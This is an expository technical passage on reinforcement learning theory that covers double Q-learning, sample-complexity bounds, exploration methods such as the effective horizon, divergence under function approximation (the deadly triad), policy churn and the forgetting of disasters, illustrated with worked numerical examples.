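Updates to B swap the roles of the two tables. B is trained on different samples, so the luck that made a* look good in A doesn't affect B's estimate of it. In the example with two worthless actions, the average becomes 0, which is correct. If the actions differ in value, the one that looks best in A is sometimes the worse one, so the target is too low on average. Double Q-learning can therefore underestimate action values, but it still converges to Q* under much the same conditions as Q-learning, provided both tables receive infinitely many updates.

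In the roulette experiment, double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster than ordinary Q-learning. Its results were more mixed on a small grid where every step gave a random reward of −12 or +10 until the agent reached a goal. Double Q-learning found clearly better policies there, but after 10,000 steps its estimate for the starting state was not much closer to the true value than ordinary Q-learning's. Li and colleagues noted in 2021 that nobody had proved that double Q-learning needs fewer samples. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still calls overestimation pervasive in many reinforcement learning algorithms.

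### Learning from a single trajectory

Without a simulator, the cost depends on μ_min, the long-run share of steps that the behaviour policy spends on its rarest state-action pair. For a fixed behaviour policy, Li and colleagues give a bound of about

1/(μ_min(1−γ)⁴Δ²) + t_mix/(μ_min(1−γ))

steps. The mixing time t_mix is roughly how long it takes until the agent's position no longer depends on where it started. The first term is the bound for the simulator with |S||A| replaced by 1/μ_min. If the agent visits all pairs equally often, the two are the same, and otherwise 1/μ_min is larger.

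The quantity 1/μ_min can be much larger than the number of state-action pairs. Suppose the agent in the fault example wrongly prefers "continue" and has an exploration rate of 0.1. The pair (Fault, stop) then occurs about once in 20,000 steps, so 1/μ_min is about 20,000, although the problem has only three state-action pairs. After a million steps, the agent has updated the entry for Normal about 999,000 times and the entry for "stop" about 50 times. Averaging reduces noise in proportion to the square root of the number of updates, so if both entries had equally noisy targets, the error for "stop" would be about 140 times the error for Normal.

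Earlier bounds were much worse. The bound in *Finite-Time Analysis of Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (Qu and Wierman, 2020) contains 1/μ_min², which adds another factor of 20,000 here. *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020) reduced this to 1/μ_min. It also lists Even-Dar and Mansour's bound for the step size 1/n, which raises the cover time (the time until the agent has visited every pair at least once) to the power 1/(1−γ). With a cover time of 20,000 and γ = 0.9, that factor alone is about 10⁴³.

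Peng (2026), in *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning*, improved the second term to a hitting time, which is the longest average time it takes to get from one pair to another when the trajectory runs backwards. In the fault example this is about 20,000 steps. Peng also proved a lower bound that holds for any step sizes that don't depend on future outcomes. It is based on pairs the agent hasn't visited yet, where no choice of step sizes can help. In a run of 20,000 steps, the agent in the fault example has a 37% chance of never trying "stop" in Fault.

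The constant step size in the bound by Li and colleagues depends on μ_min, which the agent doesn't know. In Peng's method, the agent only counts visits during the first half of the run. It then trains from scratch in the second half, with a constant step size based on the count for the least visited pair. This achieves the same rate, up to logarithmic factors.

These results again assume a fixed behaviour policy. If the policy changes during training, the rarest pair can change. In the fault example, the rarest pair becomes (Fault, continue) once the agent prefers "stop".

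### Why most problems cost less

Worst-case bounds can be far too pessimistic, and the fault example is a good case. The greedy policy is certain to be right there if every entry is within 4.5 of its true value. Peng's bound requires rewards between 0 and 1, and the rewards in the example span 101 units, so the tolerable error shrinks to 4.5/101, or about 0.045. With γ = 0.9, the first term of the bound is

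20,000 × 10⁴ / 0.045² ≈ 10¹¹

steps, before constants and logarithms. But the two actions in Fault differ only in their immediate reward. About 180 tries of "continue" bring the standard error of its average reward down to 2.2, compared with a true difference of 9.1 between the actions. An agent that prefers "continue" makes that many tries in about 190,000 steps. The reward for "stop" is always 0, so a handful of tries is enough. With sensible step sizes, a few hundred thousand steps should usually do, several hundred thousand times fewer than the bound.

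Much of the gap comes from noise. A worst-case bound has to assume that the targets are as noisy as they can possibly be and that bootstrapping amplifies the errors as much as it can. *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* (2019) gives bounds for the synchronous setting that depend on the particular problem. For step sizes 1/n^p, the main term in the bound by Even-Dar and Mansour is, for rewards of at most 1,

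(1/((1−γ)⁴Δ²))^(1/p)

and the problem-specific version is

(σ²/((1−γ)²Δ²))^(1/p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noisiest target when the next state's values are already correct. If rewards and transitions are deterministic, σ is 0 and this term vanishes, though smaller ones remain.

*Instance-optimality in optimal value estimation* (2021) proved a lower limit of this kind, which depends on the variance in the specific problem, and showed that variance-reduced Q-learning attains it for a certain class of problems once there are enough samples. *Instance-Dependent Confidence and Early Stopping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a family of problems that need only 1/(Δ²(1−γ)^(3−2λ)) samples, where λ is a parameter of the family, compared with 1/(Δ²(1−γ)³) in the worst case. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 1, that is one ten-thousandth as many samples. The paper also gives a procedure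 that estimates its own error from the data and stops when the error is small enough, so that an easy problem uses fewer samples than a hard one.

Low noise reduces the number of visits a pair needs, but it doesn't make those visits more frequent. The agent that prefers "continue" still needs about 100,000 steps, on average, to try "stop" five times in Fault.

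## Why can insufficient exploration leave errors that longer training does not remove?

Q-learning can't correct its value estimate for an action that the agent never takes. If the agent takes the action rarely enough, the error will remain after any training run of practical length. Which errors remain therefore depends largely on how the agent explores.

### Ways of exploring

An ε-greedy agent tries all non-greedy actions equally often, however bad they look. Softmax (or Boltzmann) exploration chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), so the agent often tries actions that look nearly as good as the best and rarely tries those that look terrible. In the fault example, a softmax agent with correct values and β = 1 picks "continue" in about one Fault out of 9,000, compared with one in twenty for an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1. For continuous actions, such as a steering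 angle, agents commonly add normally distributed noise to the greedy action.

*Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) calls all of these methods myopic because they use only the current estimates and ignore how uncertain those estimates are. If two non-greedy actions have the same estimate, a myopic agent tries them equally often, even if one estimate is based on two tries and the other on two million.

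Optimistic exploration handles uncertainty by assuming that whatever the agent hasn't tried is good. R-MAX is one of the simplest examples. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) describes it for deterministic problems with episodes of T steps. The agent starts with a model of the environment in which every untried action gives the highest possible reward and leaves the state unchanged. In each episode it follows the policy that is optimal in this model, and it replaces the assumed rewards and transitions with the ones it observes.

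The values in R-MAX's model are never below the true ones, so if the agent collects as much reward as the model predicts, no other policy can do better. If it collects less, it must have taken at least one action that it had never tried in that state. With S states and A actions, this can happen at most SA times, so R-MAX finds an optimal policy within SA episodes, or SAT steps if each episode lasts T steps.

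In a random environment, a single try reveals little about an action's value, so the optimism has to fade gradually. A common method is to add a bonus to each estimate. The bonus shrinks with the number of tries n, often as 1/√n, like the standard error of an average. Q-learning can include the bonus in its update target. Bootstrapping then carries it back to earlier states, so the agent heads for parts of the environment where it has little experience, even if they are many steps away.

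Despite these advantages, the most widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithms explore at random. Random exploration is simple to implement, since an ε-greedy policy takes a line of code. Dann and colleagues explain that nobody knew how to run the optimistic methods efficiently with general function approximators, because those methods require solving hard optimisation problems or sampling from complicated distributions.

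### The worst case for random exploration

Suppose an episode has 20 steps with two actions each, and only one sequence of actions earns a reward of 1, while all others earn 0. An agent that acts at random finds that sequence with probability 2⁻²⁰ per episode, so it needs about 1.05 million episodes on average, or 21 million steps. Until the first success, every episode earns 0 and the agent learns nothing about which actions are better. With 40 steps, the average rises to about a trillion episodes.

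Part of this difficulty affects any algorithm, however it explores. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there is a deterministic problem in which it needs about T × Aᵀ/2 steps, or 10.5 million here, for a 50% chance of finding an optimal policy. Random exploration needs about 14.5 million steps for the same chance because it sometimes repeats action sequences that have already failed.

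Optimism helps a great deal when different action sequences lead to the same states. Suppose a combination lock has 20 positions, where the right action moves the agent to the next position and the wrong one leads to a dead end for the rest of the episode. There are only 21 states, so R-MAX needs at most 21 × 2 × 20 = 840 steps. Random exploration still needs 14.5 million steps for an even chance of finding the right sequence. If every sequence leads to its own state, there are around a million states and R-MAX loses its advantage.

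An ε-greedy agent can be far less likely than a purely random one to find the best sequence of actions. Suppose every wrong action in the 20-step problem earns 0.01. The agent soon learns to take the wrong action every time, for a total of 0.2. To discover the sequence worth 1, it has to deviate from its greedy policy 20 times in a row. With ε = 0.1, each deviation has probability 0.05, so the whole sequence has probability 0.05²⁰, or about one in 10²⁶ episodes. The values along the greedy path are already accurate, so further training hardly changes anything.

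### Undue optimism and undue pessimism

In the fault example, 10,000 training steps include about ten visits to Fault. If the agent takes "continue" each time, the probability that it never sees the −100 is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

In about 35% of such training runs, the agent has therefore only ever received +1 for "continue". With a step size of 1/n and a table that starts at 0, it values "continue" above "stop" and so prefers the wrong action.

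Longer training does remove this error. An agent that prefers "continue" and has an exploration rate of 0.1 chooses it in 95% of Faults, so the first −100 arrives after another 10.5 Faults on average, or about 10,500 steps. If the agent had received ten rewards of +1 before that, its average reward for "continue" falls to (10 − 100)/11 ≈ −8.2, and the greedy policy switches to "stop". The chance of never seeing the −100 drops below 1% after 44 tries of "continue". If training ends before the first −100, the agent stops learning and repeats the mistake in every Fault.

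The opposite error, undervaluing a good action, is more persistent. Suppose that instead of "continue", the agent has an action called "reset", which earns +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Its average reward is +4, so it is better than "stop", which still earns 0. The agent tries "reset" first and from then on always takes the action with the higher average so far. If any of its first five tries brings the −50, the average for "reset" falls below 0 and the agent never takes it again. This happens in 41% of runs, and later losses raise the share of agents that abandon "reset" to more than half. However long training continues, their estimate for "reset" stays the same, because further steps update only the other entries.

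A permanent exploration rate of 0.1 does let the agent recover, but slowly. If the first try of "reset" brings −50, the agent needs six rewards of +10 to lift the average above 0. After that first try, it takes "reset" in only one Fault out of twenty, so six more tries take about 120,000 steps, and there is a 47% chance that at least one of them brings another −50.

In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) named this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has once sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a cold one either. They were writing about people and organisations, and offered the effect as an alternative to the usual view that risk aversion and resistance to change come from character or culture.

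The bias remains even if the agent never completely stops trying an action. Suppose an action earns +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its true value is 0. If the first try earns +1, the agent takes the action nine more times, and its estimate averages 0.1. If the first try earns −1, the agent takes it only once more, and its estimate averages −0.5. Over many agents the mean estimate is −0.2, even though each reward is a fair sample. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves a general result of this kind for learners that sample an option less when it looks inferior. He also shows that most Bayesian learners, who revise their beliefs by the rules of probability, underestimate an option's expected value.

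The hot stove effect, which keeps the estimated values of rarely tried actions too low, can occur together with the overestimation caused by the maximum in Q-learning's targets. That maximum is too high when an action's estimated value exceeds its true value. Van Hasselt's roulette experiment updated every bet equally often, so only the overestimation could appear there.

Optimistic exploration counteracts the hot stove effect. Suppose the agent adds a bonus of 90/√n to the average reward of each action, where n is the number of times it has tried that action. If its first "reset" gives a reward of −50, the average plus the bonus for "reset" is 40. The average for "stop" is 0, so its sum is 90/√n, which falls below 40 after the sixth try, and the agent returns to "reset". If the next results are good, the average for "reset" rises above 0 after about 13 Faults in total, compared with about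 120 for the ε-greedy agent.

However, no exploration method can make Faults more frequent here, because the machine moves from Normal to Fault by chance, whatever the agent does. An exploration bonus helps the agent make better use of rare visits to a state, but it can produce more visits only if the agent's actions affect how often the state occurs.

### Why random exploration often works all the same

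Deep reinforcement learning would rarely work if typical problems resembled the combination lock. To find out what makes real benchmarks easier, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 deterministic problems. Of these, 67 are based on Atari games, 55 on levels of the Procgen video games and 33 on MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. Episodes last between 10 and 200 steps. They used a program to work through every reachable state and every action, up to tens of millions of states per problem, so that they could calculate the exact values.

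They first looked at the values of the random policy, which picks every action with equal probability. In 104 of the 155 problems, an agent that acts greedily on these values is already optimal, even though it chooses each action as if all its later actions would be random.

They then trained agents for 5 million steps per problem with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of the 104 problems with this property (77%), but in only 15 of the 51 without it (29%).

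This makes sense when rewards are frequent. If every correct action earns 1 and every wrong one 0, the correct action stands out even if the agent acts randomly afterwards. But the property alone doesn't make a problem easy. The 20-step problem with a single rewarded sequence has it too, because a random agent has a 2⁻¹⁹ chance of finding the reward after the correct first action and no chance after the wrong one. The agent needs hundreds of thousands of episodes to detect such a small difference.

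The effective horizon takes both aspects into account. Its definition uses a simple algorithm called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy), which fixes the actions of an episode one after another. For the next action, GORP goes through all Aᵏ sequences of k actions. It tries each sequence m times, acts randomly until the end of the episode and averages the total rewards. It then fixes the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step. Over a whole episode of T steps, this takes

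T² × Aᵏ × m = T² × A^(k + log_A m)

steps in the environment. The effective horizon H is the smallest possible value of the exponent k + log_A m for which GORP has at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. A small H means that a little lookahead followed by a moderate number of random trials is enough.

H is about as large as T in the problem with a single rewarded sequence, so random exploration is little faster than trying every sequence. If every correct action earns a reward, H barely grows with T. The same holds if the environment gives the sum of these rewards at the end of the episode, because the random trials run to the end and include it. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions, H is at most 10.2. GORP then needs at most about 180 million steps, against a worst case of about 10²⁵. PPO and DQN both needed fewer than 1.5 million.

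Laidlaw and colleagues compared the effective horizon with four other ways of predicting how many steps training takes. One is the covering length L, the number of random episodes the agent needs for an even chance of having tried every action in every state. Another is the planning window W, the number of steps an agent must look ahead if it ignores all later rewards.

| Predicted number of steps | Rank correlation with PPO | Rank correlation with DQN | Typical factor by which it misses PPO |
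|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, T × Aᵀ/2 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| R-MAX, SAT | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 |
| Covering length, TL | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6 × 10⁶ |
| Planning window, T²Aᵂ | 0.69 | 0.58 | 10⁵ |
| Effective horizon, T²Aᴴ | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 |

The correlations cover only problems that the algorithm solved. The effective horizon ranks these problems most accurately, and its predictions are typically within a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN. It also predicts whether PPO will find an optimal policy with 86% accuracy, compared with 61% for always answering yes. For DQN its accuracy is also 86%, but the covering length and the planning window reach 85%, so the effective horizon adds little there.

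The poor results for the covering length are relevant to the convergence conditions. Q-learning is guaranteed to converge only if it visits every state-action pair infinitely often, yet these agents often found optimal policies long before they could have tried every pair once. This is partly because every episode starts in the same state and the environment is deterministic, so an agent needs only one good sequence of actions to succeed. It can score perfectly without learning sensible values for the states outside that sequence.

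In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to problems with randomness. They added "sticky actions" to each BRIDGE problem, so that the previous action has a 25% chance of repeating at every step and an agent can no longer rely on a fixed sequence. In more than half of the problems, acting greedily on the random policy's values still closed at least 95% of the gap between the lowest and optimal returns.

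The definition had to change, because GORP relies on returning to exactly the same states. The stochastic effective horizon is the smallest value of

k + log_A(1/g²)

over all k for which the following procedure gives an optimal policy. Start with the random policy's values, apply the Bellman update k − 1 times and act greedily on the result. The number g is the smallest difference, in any state and at any step, between the best and the next-best value in that result, with rewards scaled so that an episode's total lies between 0 and 1. A smaller g requires more precise estimates and hence more data.

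SQIRL, an algorithm based on this idea, explores purely at random, fits a neural network to the results and then applies a few Bellman updates. It solved 85% of the problems that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of the problems that both failed to solve. This supports the view that the popular algorithms succeed for much the same reason, although PPO or DQN solved some problems that SQIRL couldn't.

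A policy can meet the 95% criterion and still make errors in rare states. Suppose that in the fault example the agent can also idle in Normal for a reward of 0. A policy that works in Normal but always takes the wrong action, "continue", in Fault gets about 99% of the way from the worst return to the best, so it counts as having solved the problem.

### Improving by small steps

Dann and colleagues explain the success of random exploration in another way. An agent with a poor policy can improve in steps instead of discovering the optimal policy straight away. At each step, it only needs to find some better policy that its exploration reaches often enough.

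Their measure is the myopic exploration gap. Let V be the expected return of the current greedy policy and V′ that of some other policy. For a table, let c be the smallest number such that neither policy visits any state-action pair more than c times as often, at any step of the episode, as the exploring agent does. The gap is the largest value of

(V′ − V)/√c

over all alternative policies. A large improvement that exploration hardly ever reaches can therefore count for less than a small one nearby. The number of episodes that the agent spends on policies with a gap of at least G is at most about T²d/G², where d measures the complexity of the problem and is at most about SA for a table. Dann and colleagues also prove a lower bound of about d/G² for ε-greedy exploration, so the dependence on G can't be improved in general.

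In the earlier example, episodes have 20 steps with two actions available at each, every action sequence leads to its own states, and ε = 0.1. If a better policy differs from the current one in a single action, the exploring agent follows it exactly with probability 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.019, so c is about 53. If the only better policy differs in all 20 actions, c is about 10²⁶. For a given improvement, the bound on the number of episodes is proportional to c, so random exploration is practical only when changing one or a few actions is enough to improve the policy.

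Laidlaw and colleagues object that the resulting bounds are often useless. In their counterexample, the agent earns 1 for each step to the left, for a total of T if it always goes left, while always going right earns a total of T − 1. The problem is easy, with an effective horizon of 1, because the better action pays off immediately. But the analysis by Dann and colleagues doesn't rule out the agent settling on always going right. The only better policy then differs in every action, so the bound grows as Aᵀ, as in the worst case. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, any such distracting reward has this effect, however distant.

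They also see no easy way to calculate the gap for an arbitrary environment and left it out of their comparison on BRIDGE. The counterexample shows that the bound can be far too pessimistic, but it doesn't refute the underlying explanation, since we would expect an agent to improve through small changes when ε-greedy exploration works.

### When random actions don't reach every state

Wang (2026), in *Q-Measure-Learning for Continuous State RL*, trained an agent to manage the stock of two products, each with a stock level between 0 and 15. At every step the agent orders up to 10 units of the first product and up to 8 of the second, and random demand then reduces the stock. The learning method stores every visited state-action pair with a weight and estimates the value of any pair from the stored ones, with nearby pairs counting most. The behaviour policy chose all orders uniformly at random,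 which is the most an ε-greedy agent can explore (ε = 1).

In the main experiment, average demand was about 5 units of the first product and 4 of the second, the same as the average random order. Stock levels varied over the whole range. After 30,000 steps, the greedy policy closely resembled a benchmark that Wang computed from the known demand, and the value estimates had the right shape but were about 0.1 too high.

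Wang then raised average demand for the two products to about 8 and 7 units. Random orders could no longer keep up with demand, so the agent saw only states with low stock of both. The estimates remained accurate for those states but became unreliable for high stock levels, which the behaviour policy didn't reach. Wang shows this in plots without error figures, but the cause is clear enough because the learning method and the way of choosing orders had not changed.

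More training steps with the same exploration wouldn't solve the problem. Wang proves that the estimates converge for every state-action pair if the agent's visits settle into a stable long-run pattern quickly enough. But they converge to the solution of a smoothed Bellman equation, in which each value is an average over visited pairs. The bound on the distance between this solution and Q* grows with the ratio of the highest to the lowest density of visits, and is not useful for regions that the agent practically never enters. The estimates for high stock levels can therefore converge and still be wrong.

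## What changes when a neural network replaces the table?

In a table, each update changes one entry, and the entry for an unvisited state-action pair keeps its starting value. A neural network instead computes all Q-values from one set of adjustable numbers, its weights. An update for one state therefore changes the values of other states too, and states the agent has never visited get values extrapolated from the visited ones. The agent needs this sharing to learn in an environment where it rarely sees the same state twice. But the convergence proofs for Q-learning require separate entries, so they no longer apply.

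The simplest case is a linear function. It describes each state-action pair by a list of numbers x₁, x₂, …, called features, and estimates the pair's value as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … An update changes each weight in proportion to its feature:

wⱼ ← wⱼ + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ] xⱼ

The term in brackets is the same as in the table version. A table is the special case in which each state-action pair has its own feature. A neural network also learns its features, but updating one pair still changes its estimates for others.

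Suppose the machine from the fault example has a thermometer, which reads 0 when the machine is cool, 1 when it is warm and 5 when it overheats. "Stop" always earns 0, and only the immediate reward counts (γ = 0). The agent estimates the value of "continue" as w₀ + w₁x, where x is the reading. Before the machine has ever overheated, the agent learns w₀ = w₁ = 1, which is exactly right for a cool or warm machine. Then the machine overheats, the agent continues and receives −100. With α = 0.02, this single update has the following effect:

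| Reading | True value of "continue" | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cool) | +1 | +1 | −1.12 |
| 1 (warm) | +2 | +2 | −10.72 |
| 5 (overheating) | −100 | +6 | −49.12 |

The agent now stops at every temperature, because correcting the value of one state has made the values of two others wrong. Researchers call this interference. It can also undo the correction itself. About 400 further updates on "continue", half with a cool machine and half with a warm one, push the estimate for overheating back above 0. If the machine overheats only once in 10,000 steps, the correction will usually be gone before the agent needs it.

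More data of the same kind wouldn't help, since no straight line passes through all three true values. Suppose the agent always continues and the machine, when it isn't overheating, is cool half the time and warm half the time. The line with the smallest average squared error still gives "continue" in an overheating machine a value of about +5.1. The average weights each state by its frequency, so almost all of the representation error is in the rare state.

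### The deadly triad

Interference can even make the estimates grow without limit when function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data are combined. Researchers call this combination the deadly triad.

*Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) gives the standard counterexample. A version with one value per state is enough to show the mechanism. It has seven states and no rewards, so every true value is 0. Every transition leads to state 7, and γ = 0.99. The estimate is 2wᵢ + w₀ for each state i from 1 to 6, and w₇ + 2w₀ for state 7. Each state has its own weight wᵢ, and all states share w₀. Setting every weight to 0 makes the estimates exact, so the representation error is zero, and nothing in the problem is random.

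Let w₀ start at 1 and the other weights at 0. States 1 to 6 then have an estimate of 1, and state 7 has an estimate of 2. In each round, the learner updates all seven states once with α = 0.01, using the weights from the start of the round. In the first round:

- The target for every state is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98.
- States 1 to 6 are 0.98 below the target, so each of them raises w₀ by 0.0098.
- State 7 is 0.02 above the target and lowers w₀ by 0.0004.
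- In total, w₀ rises by 6 × 0.0098 − 0.0004 = 0.0584.
- This raises the estimate for state 7 to about 2.12 and the next target to about 2.10.

Updating the estimates for the first six states toward their target also raises the target. The estimate for state 7 is about 33 after 100 rounds and about 120 million after 1,000. With small step sizes, this version diverges for any γ above 15/17, or about 0.88.

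Removing any one of the three ingredients stops the divergence. With a table, updates to states 1 to 6 wouldn't affect state 7, whose own updates shrink its value towards 0. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the actual return, which is 0. Updating all states equally often is off-policy because an agent that follows these transitions would enter state 7 after one step and stay there. With on-policy data, almost every update would therefore be to state 7 and would lower w₀.

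### Linear Q-learning with a mostly greedy behaviour policy

*The Projected Bellman Equation in Reinforcement Learning* (Meyn, 2024) shows that whether linear Q-learning diverges depends on how the agent explores. Researchers had long and widely believed that it might diverge in general. The paper tests Q-learning on Baird's problem with two actions, 14 weights and a reward of 10 in state 7. With an ε-greedy policy and ε = 0.5, the estimates converged for γ = 0.95 and diverged for γ = 0.99. Smaller exploration rates made them stable for γ = 0.99 as well. When the agent explores less, more of its data come from the greedy policy, whose actions also determine the targets, so the data are less off-policy.

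Meyn's theorem covers the ε-softmax policy, the smooth alternative to ε-greedy, but with exp(κQ(s, a)) in place of exp(Q(s, a)). Once the weight vector is longer than 1, κ equals a large constant divided by that length. This is the adaptive temperature: if all weights double, κ halves and the policy stays the same. Without it, the policy would react more and more abruptly to small changes as the weights grew. Meyn proved that the weights then stay bounded with probability 1, provided that acting at random gives the learner enough variety in its features and

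ε < (1−γ)² / ((1−γ)² + γ²)

The limit is about 0.012 for γ = 0.9 and 0.0001 for γ = 0.99. Limits this low conflict with the need to explore. At the limit for γ = 0.9, an agent that prefers "stop" in the original fault example tries "continue" in about one of every 164 Faults, or about once every 164,000 steps.

Meyn's limit on ε is only a sufficient condition, and it looks much lower than necessary. Liu and colleagues ran unmodified linear Q-learning on Baird's problem with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, about a thousand times the limit, and the weights stayed bounded in all ten runs of 1,500 steps. They also proved that, for this kind of policy with sufficiently small ε, the effect of the starting weights on the expected squared length of the weight vector fades at a known rate, leaving at most a constant. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu,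 Xie and Zhang, 2026) added a rate that holds with probability 1 for individual training runs.

### Why bounded weights can still give wrong values

The constant in these bounds doesn't shrink with further training. It depends on the discount factor, the rewards, the features and the number of states and actions. For a table, the corresponding bound by Liu and colleagues has no such constant, and the error goes to zero.

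The weights may never settle. Gordon (2000) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* that, with a simple form of Sarsa and with the method behind the backgammon program TD-Gammon, the weights at worst oscillate within a bounded region. They can oscillate because a tiny change in the weights may switch the greedy action in some state. The agent then collects different data, which can push the weights back until the action switches again.

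If the weights do converge, the Q-function they give is generally not Q*. Applying the Bellman equation to a linear Q-function usually gives a function that the weights can't express, so the learner uses the closest function they can express. "Closest" means having the smallest average squared error over the state-action pairs in the data, so rare pairs have little effect. A Q-function that these two steps leave unchanged is a solution of the projected Bellman equation. In the thermometer example, the solution is the best-fitting line, and an agent that has converged to it still continues when the machine overheats.

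Until recently, nobody knew whether the projected equation had a solution outside special cases. Meyn proved that it does under certain conditions, but it is still unknown whether Q-learning converges to a solution.

Stronger assumptions do give convergence. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro, 2008) assumes the usual step sizes and a fixed behaviour policy that tries every action. Its main condition is that, for any Q-function the weights can express, the average of its square over the actions taken in training exceeds 2γ² times the same average over greedy actions. This must hold by some fixed margin for every greedy policy the weights can produce. The condition as first published, which Liu and colleagues still quote, lacked the factor of 2. Melo and colleagues added it in a corrected version.

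Under this condition, the weights converge with probability 1 to the only solution of the projected equation, which is Q* if the weights can express Q*. But Melo and colleagues say the condition will seldom hold in practice. If the features are equally large for all actions, for example, it can hold only for γ below 0.71, which is a discount horizon of less than about 3.4 steps.

They also proved that linear Sarsa converges if its exploration rate is fixed and its policy changes smoothly enough with the weights. With a table, Sarsa reaches Q* only if exploration falls to zero over time. In linear Sarsa, reducing exploration toward zero makes the policy nearly greedy, so small changes in the weights can change it abruptly and the guarantee no longer applies.

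Other analyses assume that the behaviour policy is already close to optimal, or that applying the Bellman update to a function the features can express always gives another such function. Some assumption of this kind is probably necessary. Liu and colleagues cite a proof by Kane and colleagues that finding an optimal policy is NP-hard even if the features can express Q* exactly, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

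### Target networks and replay buffers

DQN uses all three parts of the deadly triad and yet often trains successfully. Two additions to Q-learning help to stabilise it.

The learner keeps a copy of the network, called the target network, and updates it only occasionally. It computes its targets from the copy, so they stay fixed while the main network adjusts to them. If the copy in Baird's example stays the same for 500 rounds at a time, all seven states have a constant target of 1.98. Eight weights can fit seven values exactly, so every estimate settles at 1.98. When the learner updates the copy, the next target is 0.99 × 1.98 ≈ 1.96, and over many updates the values fall to the correct 0.

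This works because the weights can fit every target. If they can't, the error in each fit enters the next targets. A target network doesn't change which values learning can converge to. Meyn points out that if linear Q-learning converges with step sizes that go to zero, the limit must solve the projected Bellman equation, with or without a target network.

The replay buffer stores past transitions, and each update uses a random batch of them. This keeps successive updates from relying on runs of nearly identical situations and lets the learner use each experience several times. However, much of the data comes from older policies, which makes training more off-policy. The buffer also has a limited size, so new transitions eventually replace old ones. In a typical DQN set-up, the learner uses a transition in about eight updates on average before it is replaced.

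### How much does the policy change from one update to the next?

Since each update affects many states, it may also change the agent's choices in many of them. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured this on 15 Atari games by counting the states in the replay buffer where a single update changed the greedy action. The average share was about 9% for a variant of DQN and about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a different architecture and training set-up. At around 10% per update, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its greedy action about a million times in the average state.

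This surprised specialists. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes for the greedy action to change in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000.

Churn continues after the agent has stopped improving. In Pong, where the trained policy is arguably optimal, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of states. The score stayed the same, so this churn needn't be harmful, but the agent's action in a particular state can depend on which update was the last.

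To find the cause, Schaul and colleagues trained agents normally for 50 million frames and then changed one part of the set-up at a time. Churn stayed high when they fixed the distribution of the training data or replaced bootstrapped targets with completed returns. It dropped sharply only when they replaced deep learning with a linear function. Most switches were between actions with different effects. A method that artificially widens the small differences between actions' estimated values reduced churn substantially, so those small differences do contribute. Schaul and colleagues consider deep learning with high-variance updates the most likely explanation. Each update uses a batch of only 32 transitions but changes the estimates across much of the state space.

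Churn also helps the agent explore. In many games, the DQN variant learned well with ε = 0 after the first 2% of training, because its changing greedy policy produced enough variety. In another test, choosing actions with the target network, which changed only every 120,000 frames, removed most of the churn from the agent's behaviour and sometimes lowered its performance. When ε was also cut to 0, performance collapsed in most games. But exploration needs far less churn than DQN produces, since a policy that changed only once in about 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit.

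Unlike ε-greedy exploration, churn probably favours actions whose estimated values are close to the highest. This can keep the agent away from deadly actions, but it can also leave a good action untried if its estimated value is much too low.

Schaul and colleagues connect churn with an earlier experiment, in which a copy of a well-trained agent continued to learn from data that the original policy generated. Even with such good data, the copy could become unstable or collapse. Because it didn't choose the actions itself, it never collected data on the consequences of its own errors, which would have corrected them. An agent that generates all its own data also lacks this correction in states it rarely visits.

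Long training can also reduce a network's ability to learn. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, and reinforcement learning is prone to it because the training targets keep changing. For example, some units may stop responding to any input and no longer contribute to learning. A network that has lost plasticity may keep its old values but be slow to correct an error that appears late in training. Forgetting is a separate problem, in which the network learns new values easily but loses old ones that were right.

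### Forgetting disasters

An agent that has learned to avoid a disaster can forget the danger once it stops producing examples of it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes this cycle. At first the agent has many accidents, and the network learns low values for the actions that lead to them. As accidents become rare, examples of them leave the replay buffer. Further updates then change the values of dangerous states as a side effect, without accident examples to correct them, until the network overestimates the value of a dangerous action and the agent has another accident.

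A larger penalty for accidents doesn't solve the problem, because the penalty is lost when the accident is dropped from the replay buffer. Keeping all experience only slows the forgetting. If an agent has 1,000 accidents early on and then trains safely for 100 million steps, accidents make up about one in 100,000 stored transitions. With random batches of 32, about one update in 3,000 includes an accident. A table doesn't have this problem, since its entry for a dangerous action stays the same until the agent takes that action again.

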